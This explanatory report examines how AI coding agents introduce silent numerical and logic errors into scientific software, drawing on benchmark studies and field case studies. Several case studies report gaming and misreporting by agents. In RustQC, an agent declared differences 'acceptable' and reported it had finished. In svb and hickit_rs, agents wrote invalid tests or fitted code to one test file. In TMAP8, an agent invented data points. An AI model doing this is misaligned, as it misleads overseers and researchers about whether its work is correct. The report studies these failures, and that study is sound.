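In the second row, cos u is 1 − 2 × 10^−16. Numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10^−16 apart, so the computer stores 1 − 2.2 × 10^−16 instead. Subtracting that from 1 and dividing by 4 × 10^−16 gives 0.555, which looks reasonable but is 11 per cent too high. A test at u = 1 would pass with either form, so it would not catch a later edit that "simplified" the good version back to the bad one.

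In the study's example, u stands for an expression made of nested logarithms. The original formula lost an average of 4.5 of its 53 binary digits of precision, and Opus 4.8's version lost 2.6. Herbie's version, which replaced the logarithms with short polynomials but kept the inaccurate subtraction, lost 15.3.

Other rewrites changed the answer. In one formula with three branches, Phi4 replaced the term y³ with |y³|. The two differ only when y is negative, where they have opposite signs, so a test that used only positive values would miss the change.

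The models' rewrites often changed the formula's meaning. Opus 4.8 preserved it in 54 per cent of its rewrites, GPT-4o mini in 23 per cent and Phi4 in 16 per cent. Telling the models how accurate their earlier attempts had been and letting them try again did not raise Opus 4.8's figure.

The models had particular trouble with long constants. Of the 277 formulas that contained them, the models improved between 8 and 22 per cent, while Herbie improved 88 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how language models split text into tokens. GPT-OSS splits the constant −5.99633501014107895267 × 10 into twelve tokens, and copying one digit wrong changes the function. Numerical libraries contain many constants like this because programmers often compute special functions from tables of coefficients.

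These rates probably overstate the danger in a real library. The formulas are artificial and average 76 operations, and the models worked from a prompt. A coding agent in a repository can run the old and new versions side by side, and would catch most sign errors if it tested negative inputs.

### Programs that ran and gave the wrong energy

In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote whole programs to solve problems from physics, chemistry and optimisation with methods designed for quantum computers. The researchers ran each program and compared its output with that of a trusted conventional solver, within a set tolerance. If the program crashed, ran out of time or gave the wrong number, the model could try again, up to ten times.

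Averaged over the five models, 88 to 91 per cent of runs on the two easiest problems succeeded within ten tries, but only 3 per cent did on the hardest. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was the strongest model overall.

Failures varied by AI model on two of the problems, finding the energy of a hydrogen molecule and simulating the Schwinger model, a simplified theory of charged particles in one dimension. Each AI model had up to 800 attempts at each problem. The counts of wrong numbers below are the reported failure totals multiplied by the reported share of failures that were wrong numbers.

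| Model | Hydrogen: failed attempts | Of which ran but gave a wrong number | Schwinger: failed attempts | Of which ran but gave a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 793 | 22 | 800 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 791 | 439 | 786 | 61 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 670 | 355 | 784 | 90 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 712 | 621 | 742 | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 670 | 478 |

Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their errors shift from crashes to numerical inaccuracy. GPT-5.2's failures fit this pattern on both problems, with 91 and 71 per cent of them due to inaccuracy. However, it produced far fewer wrong answers than most of the other models on hydrogen, partly because a run ended as soon as it succeeded. It produced the most on the Schwinger model, because its programs ran where the other models' programs crashed.

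The pattern is also less consistent across all five problems. GPT-5.2 mostly ran out of time on the hardest one, so wrong numbers made up only about 36 per cent of its failures overall, compared with 42 per cent for Qwen3-Coder 480B. DeepSeek's low counts reflect a formatting problem, since it kept adding prose to its code.

In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model the correct answer after a failure. This made no significant difference, and they suggest that developers may therefore manage without a reference answer. That seems too optimistic, because the conventional solver determined whether the model should stop or try again in every run. A scientist with no such solver would have accepted the first program that ran.

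### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Most of the evidence about real libraries comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts with a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the developers addressed that request or bug. The model writes a patch, and SWE-bench runs tests that the model has not seen, including those the developers changed along with their own fix. The patch counts as correct if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

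In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers screen the tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. Four scientific libraries supply 30 per cent of these tasks: 75 come from the symbolic algebra library SymPy, 32 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy and 22 from the labelled-array library xarray. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a package for building websites, and none come from NumPy or SciPy.

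SWE-bench checks a model's fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that only a different fix would introduce. It also leaves out every test file that the developers did not change.

### Accepted patches that were wrong

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's whole test suite on 877 accepted patches by three agents from late 2024, one of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixty-eight patches, or 7.8 per cent, failed. A project like NumPy, which runs its tests on every pull request, would have caught most such errors before merging.

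Patches that pass a full test suite matter more for silent errors. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to write tests that would expose differences in behaviour between the agent's patch and the developers' patch. About 30 per cent of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the correct behaviour was not clear from the bug reports. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all of their project's tests. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 per cent of all accepted patches were wrong, but the true figure could be higher because some of the undecided patches may also be wrong.

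*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches among those accepted by December 2024 in SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. It attributed most of these to missing tests and some of the others to a faulty program that misread the test logs.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more recent models, collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 then wrote extra tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for lines near the patch that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. About one in five of the accepted patches (2,184) failed the extra tests.

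GPT-5's first draft of extra tests exposed a wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Extending the tests to run the lines they had missed raised this only to 198, while writing tests against plausible wrong patches raised it to 251.

New tests can also be too strict. In 53 tasks, the tests required a detail of the developers' patch that the bug report didn't mention, and the researchers corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks instead reduces the failures to 1,683, or 15 per cent.

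| Library | Tasks | Tasks with at least one wrong accepted patch |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 75 | 34 (45%) |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 9 (28%) |
| Astropy | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| xarray | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| All other projects | 349 | 181 (52%) |

The four scientific libraries together had a slightly lower rate than the other projects, 46 per cent against 52, though Astropy's was very high.

Not all of these wrong patches would cause silent errors. The researchers classified 100 of them and found 47 logic mistakes and 35 partial fixes, but they did not record how many would crash and how many would return a wrong value. Wang and colleagues describe a wrong scikit-learn patch that makes a clustering function stop with an error message on some valid settings, which is inconvenient but would not lead anyone to publish a false result.

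### A curve through mismatched points

A patch to seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts, is a better example of a silent error. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and a user had asked for it to handle missing data. The right approach is to drop any row in which either value is missing. In late 2024, an IBM agent wrote a patch that removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. If x and y have the same number of missing values but in different rows, the patch pairs the wrong values without raising an error. The patch passed the benchmark's test, in which both columns had missing values.

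Yu and colleagues object that this patch fails when only x has gaps, because the user gets an error message where a curve should be. The code they print can also go wrong without any message. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, and one value is missing from each column:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | missing |

Rows 2 to 4 are complete and give the correct line, y = 2x. The patch keeps 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the x column and 2, 4, 6 and 8 from the y column. Both lists have four values, so the length check passes, and the function pairs them by position as (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6) and (5, 8). These points lie exactly on y = 2x − 2, so the user sees a perfect fit even though every fitted value is too low by 2.

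This is the same mistake as in the chemists' NMR script, which also matched two lists by position. The length check makes the mistake worse in one way, because a reviewer might see the check and assume the author had thought about missing data.

One agent working on a SymPy bug removed a safeguard. A user had reported that, with automatic simplification turned off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but the agent skipped it whenever simplification was off, so SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The existing tests covered only ordinary points.

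### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Maintainers might catch some of these mistakes in review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Two work on scikit-learn, and the others work on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

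Maintainers also disagree with one another about patches written by people, so METR included 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on SWE-bench's tests, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. For scikit-learn alone, the gap was 18 points.

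A rejected patch may still be correct, because reviewers could reject it for being badly written as well as for not working or breaking other code. Many of the rejections were about style. Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly turned patches that failed the tests into patches with only stylistic faults. The conditions were also difficult, since the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the reviewers could not run the tests themselves. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

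### Faster code

*SWE-fficiency* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to speed up widely used scientific Python libraries, and tests that passed before the change must still pass afterwards. The paper warns that agents able to do this can also introduce "subtle correctness regressions".

One of their examples is a pandas function that turns a labelled column of data into a dictionary. A human expert made it 1.38 times as fast by removing an unnecessary step for each element. GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, made it 1.98 times as fast by first converting the whole column to a Python list. The list holds the same values for plain numbers, but when NumPy converts an array of nanosecond timestamps to a list, it returns large whole numbers where the user might expect dates. GPT-5 mini's patch may well handle this correctly, but a shortcut like this needs a test for every type of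 data, and the project's existing tests may not cover them all.

A rule that old tests must still pass would also let through the one-pass variance formula. To measure how often speed-ups change results, someone would have to write tests aimed at plausible mistakes, as Yu, Cao and colleagues did for bug fixes. The closest available figure is that 46 per cent of Opus 4.8's formula rewrites changed the formula's meaning. That rate is probably much too high for speed-ups to a real library, where the agent can run the tests and fix whatever fails.

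### Where the benchmarks stood in late 2026

According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier. OpenAI cited flaws in the tests' design and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training.

If a model has memorised the developers' fix, it will also pass the strengthened tests, and its measured error rate will be lower than on new code. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their 2026 study by repeating the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to avoid it. The stronger tests lowered scores there by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Hidden errors were therefore at least as common on code the models were less likely to have memorised.

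Newer benchmarks are meant to grade what a maintainer would care about. The coding company Cognition published FrontierCode in June 2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours building its tasks, and that each task has a maintainer's own list of criteria, including correct behaviour and not breaking existing features. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. However, a score that combines several criteria does not show how many failures were wrong results.

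### Fewer errors or better hidden ones

People who worry about AI-written changes often conflate the claim that models make fewer errors as they improve with the claim that the remaining errors are harder to see. The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues lets us check each claim separately because it includes results for many models that all worked through a bare command line. Each row of the table adds up to 100 per cent of the 500 tasks.

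| Model | Failed the project's tests | Passed them but failed the stronger tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 76.8% | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 35.2% | 19.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 35.0% | 16.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (November 2025) | 25.6% | 16.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (December 2025) | 28.2% | 15.0% | 56.8% |

The data support the first claim. The share of tasks with a wrong patch of either kind fell from 83 per cent with GPT-4o to 42 per cent with Claude 4.5 Opus.

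They support the second claim in a limited sense. The project's tests missed 8 per cent of GPT-4o's failures and 39 per cent of Claude 4.5 Opus's. Much of this difference is almost automatic, because an agent that can run some tests will tend to start by fixing the failures it can see. The higher share doesn't mean that each hidden error has become subtler, and from May 2025 onwards hidden errors also became slightly less common.

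Of the patches that passed their tests, 28 per cent of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 22 per cent of Claude 4.5 Opus's, a much smaller improvement than the headline scores suggest. Maintainers reviewing a passing patch will mainly want to know this error rate. Out of 500 tasks, GPT-4o produced 116 passing patches, 32 of them wrong, and Claude 4.5 Opus produced 372, 82 of them wrong. A project that merged every passing patch would have taken on more hidden errors from Claude 4.5 Opus, along with far more correct fixes.

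The formula experiment had a similar result. GPT-4o mini and Opus 4.8 each produced about 2,020 rewrites. The faults that would be easiest to notice, invalid code and rewrites that had no value for inputs the original could handle, fell from 503 with GPT-4o mini to 16 with Opus 4.8. Rewrites that simply returned a different value fell much less, from 869 to 574, and those that dropped a variable or all the conditions rose from 184 to 337. Age alone may not explain these differences, because GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and Opus 4.8 is a large one from 2026. The same caution applies to the quantum programs, where the models came from different companies and were released within about seven months of one another.

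In these studies, "harder to see" means harder for a program's tests to detect. METR's experiment can't show whether reviewers also find the remaining errors harder to spot, because it counted the patches that maintainers rejected. A wrong patch that fooled a maintainer would have been counted as accepted.

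## Coding agents at work on scientific packages in use

Unlike a benchmark, work on a real package doesn't end when the tests pass, because developers who use an agent still have to release the result and take responsibility for it. Several teams have described what went wrong when they did this work. The largest collection of their accounts is Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues' *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report that OpenAI published in July 2026. It contains eight case studies, mostly from biology, written by the people who did the work.

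### What the field report can show

Two OpenAI employees collected the case studies after the projects had finished. The teams had followed no common protocol, and Li and colleagues warn that the selection is narrow and unrepresentative. They asked every team about obstacles and failures and checked the answers for consistency, but they did not rerun every benchmark or confirm every result. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells Codex, the agent that most of the teams used. Its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the case studies. It is also unclear which agents some teams used. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a web summary with the same title, lists five projects that used Codex alone and three that combined it with Anthropic's Claude Code, but one team reports using Claude Code throughout.

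The case studies therefore can't provide error rates. Nobody counted the edits, and people whose projects collapsed had little to submit. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing, as they are from the historical cases. The accounts are better evidence of the kinds of error agents make, because one well-described mistake is enough to show that agents make it, and contributors who were pleased with their projects had little reason to invent failures.

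### Two neural networks that only looked alike

MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments, called peptides, a cell will display on its surface for the immune system to inspect. The molecules that hold the peptides vary with the gene variants, or alleles, a person carries. Researchers use the predictions to choose targets for cancer vaccines, among other things.

The package depended on an old version of TensorFlow, and its developers wanted to move it to PyTorch, another machine-learning library, without changing its predictions. Between late January and mid-March 2026, Claude Code and Codex changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The developers released the result as version 2.2.0.

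The new version loads the old network's trained weights, the numbers it learned from data. But the weights don't record every setting, and one that caused trouble was the padding of convolutions. A convolution slides a small window along its input and combines the values inside. At each end, the window extends past the input, so the library needs a rule for the missing values.

A window that averages three neighbouring values extends past both ends of the input 2, 4, 6. If the library fills the missing positions with zeros, the output is 2, 4 and 3.33. If it repeats the value at the edge, the output is 2.67, 4 and 5.33. A programmer who doesn't specify the rule gets the library's default, so two networks with matching layers and identical weights can give different predictions. Other discrepancies in MHCflurry came from genuine numerical differences between the libraries and from small mistakes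 in copying the network specifications.

The developers checked the new version against the old one on 315 combinations of allele and peptide, and required close agreement on every quantity the package predicts. This test would probably catch a padding mistake, which would affect nearly every input, but it might miss a fault confined to a rare allele or an unusual peptide. The 315 combinations cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are 20⁹, or 512 billion, possible peptides of nine amino acids.

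At first the team used only Claude Code. When subtle numerical problems persisted, they added Codex and had one agent review the other's work, swapping the roles whenever progress stalled. They believe the two agents caught different errors. However, the reviews sometimes led the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs, and getting the predictions to agree still took a lot of human questioning. The team didn't run a comparison with a single agent over the same period, so the benefit of pairing is only their impression.

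Sergey Feldman, one of the developers, had tried the same migration in early 2025 with an open-source agent called aider, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He gave up after a week and about 200 commits (saved sets of edits), having moved one component. He now blames the models more than the tools, and thinks the job was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Earlier attempts by people had failed because of similar discrepancies.

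The developers say users have upgraded smoothly. That is good evidence that the package installs and runs, but weaker evidence that its predictions are right, since few users would notice a small change in them.

### What 99.8 per cent agreement means

Sequencing machines read RNA as millions of short strings, called reads. A program named STAR finds where in the genome each read came from, and biologists count the reads from each gene to measure that gene's activity. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but its development seems to have stopped. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and colleagues used Claude Code to write a replacement, rustar-aligner, in the programming language Rust. Scverse, a consortium for single-cell biology software, now maintains it.

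The team used the output of STAR, the existing program, as the standard for the new one. They ran both programs on 10,000 yeast reads and compared each read's position, the details of its match and three related fields. The programs agreed on 99.815 per cent of single reads and 99.883 per cent of paired ones.

Those figures allow for ties. Some reads fit two places equally well, and STAR picks one more or less arbitrarily, so even a perfect copy could pick the other. Without that allowance, the programs agreed on the position of 96.5 per cent of single reads, according to scverse's *STAR compatibility*. Ties therefore account for most of the disagreement, and fewer than 20 reads in 10,000 differ for some other reason. In the paired test, all but 22 of the 16,306 alignments were identical, according to scverse's *rustar-aligner* page.

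Progress had stalled for a while at about 90 per cent. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one could lower the score, and the agent would then undo the fix. The team got past this by letting the agent add diagnostic output to both STAR and the new program. They traced individual reads through both programs until the results diverged, then corrected the cause, accepting lower scores along the way.

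One of the bugs was a >= where STAR has >. When a program tracks the best match found so far and a later candidate ties with it, > keeps the earlier match and >= replaces it. Reads with a single best candidate come out the same either way, so the mistake barely shows in the output. The agent also copied decisions from parts of STAR that are active only for long reads. Tracing exposed this too, because edits to the inactive code had no effect.

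The comparison could not reveal errors in fields it left out. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used workflow for RNA data, three more faults appeared. The program counted unmapped reads in the wrong categories. It dropped some information about paired reads, which made the gene activity estimates from another program, Salmon, less accurate. It also reported every quality score 33 too high.

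A quality score Q means the machine has a 10^(−Q/10) chance of having misread a letter. Text files store Q + 33 so that each score is a printable character, while the binary format stores Q itself. Adding 33 by mistake doubled the average score from about 33, which means one error in about 2,000 letters, to about 66, which means one in about 4 million. Anyone who knew the usual range would be suspicious of the second figure, but the loss of accuracy in Salmon would be much harder to spot.

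The effect of the remaining disagreements depends on how they are spread across genes. In a dataset of 186 million reads, 0.185 per cent is about 344,000 reads. Spread evenly, they would change each gene's count by a fifth of a per cent at most, which is negligible. If they clustered in a few genes with similar sequences, they could change those counts considerably. Even then, a comparison of healthy and diseased tissue would be largely unaffected if the error were the same size in both groups, because it would cancel out of the ratio.

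Yeast is also an easy test. STAR specializes in mapping reads that span a splice junction, where the cell has cut a section out of the RNA. Only about one yeast gene in twenty has such a section, whereas most human genes have several. Neither program mapped a read that the other missed, but zero cases in 10,000 reads is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or some 56,000 reads in the larger dataset.

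The field report contains a small error that shows how lightly these accounts were checked. It gives the size of STAR's yeast genome index as 10,862 entries. According to scverse's *Migrating from STAR*, that was the number of entries that differed between the two programs before the team fixed them all.

### Inputs that small tests left out

Biologists check the quality of RNA data before interpreting it, and the nf-core/rnaseq workflow runs fifteen separate tools for this. Philip Ewels, who wrote the original workflow, had an agent combine them into a single Rust program, RustQC. In *rewrites.bio*, Ewels (2026) reports that the agent matched the first tool's output within an hour and that he had a trial version covering all fifteen tools by the end of the weekend, although he had never written Rust. Matching the original tools' output in every respect took another month.

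Ewels ran the old and new tools on public data from several organisms and compared their output files, rather than reviewing the code line by line. Small test files weren't enough, because many unusual cases appeared only in datasets of realistic size. If one read in a million has an odd feature that the code mishandles, a test on 10,000 reads has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a read, while a dataset of 186 million reads would include about 186. Simulated data may contain none, since real sequencing runs have faults that simulators don't reproduce well.

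Most of the errors were small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost none were crashes. The agent had usually noticed the differences, but it called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" and reported that it had finished. Some may have been harmless, but Ewels refused to let the agent decide which, and relied on an automatic comparison that flagged every changed value, column and heading.

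*LLM-assisted development of Rust for high-performance bioinformatics software* (Xu and Qin, 2026) describes similar problems in a project that OpenAI's report does not cover. The program, hickit_rs, processes data on which parts of a folded genome lie close together, and it replaces scripts written in Bash and AWK.

In one failure, the agent's code read only the first piece of a gzip file, which can consist of several compressed pieces joined end to end. The code gave no error but returned too few records. The agent repeatedly proposed fixes to the code that interprets the records, where the symptom appeared. The shortfall was large in this case, but if a laboratory had joined the files from two runs of similar size, the program would have read about half the data, and a researcher might have mistaken the result for a small experiment.

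Another failure came from AWK's conventions for blank lines and spaces. Suppose a script adds up a column and divides by AWK's line counter, which includes blank lines. Ten values that total 50, with one blank line among them, give 50/11, or 4.55. A Rust version that skips blank lines gives the correct mean, 5. The two programs agree on test data without blank lines, so the unit tests pass. Xu and Qin recommend saving the old script's output on real datasets and testing the new program against it, though in this invented example the old output is wrong.

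Xu and Qin also saw Claude Code make a failing test pass with a narrow change that suited one input file. The program then failed on a different real dataset. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI saw the same tendency when he asked GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Early proposals included doing fewer rounds of error correction and hard-coding the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. More detailed instructions prevented this in hifiasm. Xu and Qin's remedy is to add at least one new test or input file every time the agent tries again. They say their three kinds of failure recurred across three rewrites, but don't say how often each occurred.

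### When the test or the data is wrong

All these checks assume that the expected answer is right. That assumption failed during the development of HelixForge, a tool from a company called MinosAI. HelixForge inserts mutations into real sequencing reads to make genomes with known mutations, which are used to test mutation-finding software. Reads that carry a genuine mutation should normally come from both strands of the DNA. An audit step checked this balance and reported a problem, but the problem came from the way the audit had reduced the number of reads. Chance alone can unbalance a small sample. For example, ten reads drawn fairly from two equal groups split 8 to 2 or worse about 11 per cent of the time.

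The agents responded by changing the code that inserts mutations, although that code was correct. The team eventually traced the false alarm to a fault in the audit. If they hadn't, the agents might have kept changing the correct code until it passed the faulty check.

HelixForge also had an ordinary silent error, because early versions didn't fully handle overlapping edits. If one edit deletes letters 100 to 105 and another changes letter 103, the second has nothing left to change. The resulting genomes looked plausible but were wrong. Such an error could distort judgements about other software, since a program that correctly didn't report the missing mutation would be marked down. HelixForge now stops with an error when it can't apply an edit safely. Outsiders can use the program through a website but can't inspect its code.

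Agents can also write bad tests. Ferguson used Claude Code to build svb, a library that compresses numbers, including the raw signals from some DNA sequencers. The agent repeatedly substituted simplified, incorrect methods and wrote plausible but invalid tests that passed. He caught the substitutions by reading the code after every round. The finished library also has to exchange data correctly with an existing one, a check that doesn't rely on the agent to define the correct output.

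An independent case from nuclear engineering shows how an agent can carry over an error from a paper. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used agents to extend TMAP8, an open-source program from Idaho National Laboratory. TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. The agents built two validation cases, which compare the program's results with published experiments, and did not change its core routines.

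The first experiment measured how tritium escapes from an irradiated ceramic as it heats up. Radiation leaves defects in the ceramic, and these trap tritium. Heat frees it in two ways, because atoms escape from the traps and the traps themselves disappear:

change in trapped tritium per second = newly trapped − αC − kC

Here C is the concentration of trapped tritium, α is the rate at which atoms escape and k is the rate at which traps disappear. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, left out the last term. Bhave and colleagues attribute the omission to an ambiguity in the 2015 paper that the agent was following. Without the term, the model overestimated the trapped tritium and responded wrongly to the loss of defects. The team found the problem through human review and extensive testing, after automated checks alone did not reveal it.

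Comparing the model with the experiment might not have revealed the missing term. With the published constants, atoms at 700 kelvin escape from traps more than 300 times faster than the traps disappear, so the missing term may have changed the release curve only slightly. Even the corrected model initially had a root-mean-square difference of 23.1 per cent from the measurements. Adjusting eight constants to fit the data reduced this to 9.2 per cent. The same adjustment could have compensated for a missing term, much as adjustments to NASA's Mars model probably hid its faulty cloud opacity.

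In the second case, the team asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to read data points off a graph of experimental results. It followed some of the complicated trends but missed some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The team ended up reading the graph by hand. If they had used the invented points, a correct simulation could have failed validation, or someone could have adjusted the model to fit false data.

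### Speed-ups that left every byte alone

The simplest success in the field report, speeding up HI.SIM, needed almost no supervision. HI.SIM simulates the reads that a DNA sequencing machine would produce. Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2, and later GPT-5.6, to find ways to make it faster. The models' combined changes cut its running time by 31 per cent over four workloads, and the output files stayed byte-for-byte identical.

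Most of the edits were small. The agents removed repeated divisions, copied sequences in blocks and wrote output in fewer, larger pieces. Even edits like these can change a number. Programmers often replace a division with multiplication by the reciprocal, but in double precision 3/10 gives 0.3 while 3 × 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004. A byte-for-byte comparison catches every such difference that reaches the output, without anyone having to set a tolerance or judge which differences matter. It also leaves an agent little room to excuse a discrepancy, which probably explains why the project could proceed with so little human help.

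The guarantee covers only the inputs the agents tried, and all four workloads used the same settings for read length and error rate. Still, one of the agents' changes corrected an existing defect, a miscalculated memory buffer exposed by reads with many insertions.

Shringarpure considered a byte-for-byte match too strict for hifiasm. He required the optimised version to put simulated reads in the same order as the original, to within 10^−12 on a numerical score. The best version was 25.1 per cent faster on simulated data and 14.7 per cent faster on real human data. The real data had no known correct order, so he compared how many overlaps between reads each version found. The totals differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, which is probably harmless but shows that the program's behaviour changed.

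Identical output isn't a feasible goal for many rewrites. The Rust version of bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics, draws random numbers, so its output could match the original's only statistically.

### What the projects gained

Several projects produced large speedups. RustQC cut the time needed to check one large dataset from 15 hours 34 minutes of sequential running time to about 15 minutes. HelixForge was about 60 times faster than the standard tool, though the team tested it on one person's DNA and a small part of one chromosome. Xu and Qin report that hickit_rs was 8 to 10 times faster than the scripts it replaced. Faster programs can also help correctness, since a team that can repeat an analysis in 15 minutes has time to test it on more data.

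Some of the work also improved the results. The team found that the tool HelixForge replaced left a recognisable signature on nearly every read it edited. HelixForge almost eliminated the signature and cut the average error in mutation frequency from 0.076 to 0.034.

Leaving old software alone is also risky. If nobody maintains STAR, its existing defects will go unfixed, and fewer people will be able to install it as computers change. Several new maintainers have joined rustar-aligner since it came close to matching STAR. MHCflurry's developers had wanted to replace TensorFlow for years. Agents can make errors and still bring these gains, as long as someone finds the errors before release.

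Time savings are harder to judge. Bhave and colleagues estimate that a validation case that once took an experienced developer four or five days took about six hours with an agent, but they stress that this was not a controlled comparison. Li and colleagues estimate that agents could save NumPy's maintainers about 650 hours a year, assuming that agents would save two hours on each of the 326 maintenance changes they counted in 2025 and that review and testing would take as long as before. In their own case studies, however, much of the human effort went into checking the agents' work, and extra checking could use up some of the two hours.

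Easy rewrites may also divide reviewers among too many versions of the same program. Ewels and Xu's group have each produced a Rust version of FastQC, a popular quality-control program. Simon Andrews, who wrote the original, did not want a Rust version to replace it. Ewels therefore contributed his improvements to the original Java code, keeping users and reviewers on one program. The Java version became three times as fast, and Ewels now hopes to make his own rewrite unnecessary.

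### The errors and how people found them

In the table below, an ordinary test checks a program's main results on a small, typical input. None of the teams measured what the last column shows, so its entries are judgements based on the descriptions of each error.

| Error | Project | How people found it | Would an ordinary test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different default settings, such as padding | MHCflurry | Comparing predictions with the old version's | Yes, if it used the old version's predictions |
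| >= in place of > | rustar-aligner | Tracing single reads through both programs | Only if the input contained a tie |
| Quality scores 33 too high, missing information on paired reads | rustar-aligner | Running the whole workflow | Yes, but only if it checked those fields |
| Unusual inputs mishandled | RustQC | Running full-sized real datasets | Probably not |
| Small differences that the agent called acceptable | RustQC | Automatic comparison of output files | Yes, unless the agent could set the tolerance |
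| Overlapping edits mishandled | HelixForge | Not reported | Only if the input contained an overlap |
| Correct code altered to satisfy a faulty audit | HelixForge | Checking the audit itself | No, because the check was at fault |
| Incorrect methods with invalid tests | svb | Reading the code | Yes, if someone other than the agent supplied the answers |
| Missing term in an equation | TMAP8 | Human review and extensive testing | Probably not |
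| Invented data points | TMAP8 | Not reported; the team then read the graph by hand | No, because they would have become the expected values |
| Compressed file read only in part | hickit_rs | Noticing that the record count was too low | Only if the file had several pieces |
| Lost conventions for blank lines and spaces | hickit_rs | Comparing with the old scripts on real data | No, the unit tests passed |
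| Code fitted to one test file | hickit_rs | Trying a different dataset | No, the code passed the tests it was fitted to |

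## Defects in an AI rewrite of a Bayesian statistics package

Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI wrote this case study for Li and colleagues. Because bayesm and its Rust rewrite both draw random numbers, Bai and Ho needed a looser standard than identical output, and the basic rewrite met it. They then added two extensions, in which coding agents introduced three faults that affected the results. Each fault got past at least one reasonable-sounding check.

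The original bayesm is an R package for applied microeconomics and quantitative marketing, according to its introduction on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. Economists use it, for example, to estimate from people's choices how much they care about price. Peter Rossi published it in 2005 and still maintains it. R Observatory's *bayesm* lists 13 packages that depend on it and about 251,300 downloads a year. Bai and Ho kept their version in a separate repository and left both extensions as draft pull requests, so the faults did not reach users of the original.

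### Posterior distributions and random draws

Suppose a company wants to know how strongly a price rise puts customers off. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible answer was before anyone saw the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each answer is afterwards:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data

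The middle of the posterior serves as the estimate, and the posterior's width shows the uncertainty. Most realistic models have no formula for either, so a program called a sampler draws thousands of random values from the posterior, drawing more plausible values more often. The average of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of them is the usual uncertainty interval.

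Most samplers generate each draw by moving some distance from the previous one. Neighbouring draws therefore tend to be similar, and 10,000 of them may give only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Statisticians call that smaller number the effective sample size. They also run several series of draws, or chains, and calculate R-hat, which is close to 1 when the chains agree. Bai and Ho required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

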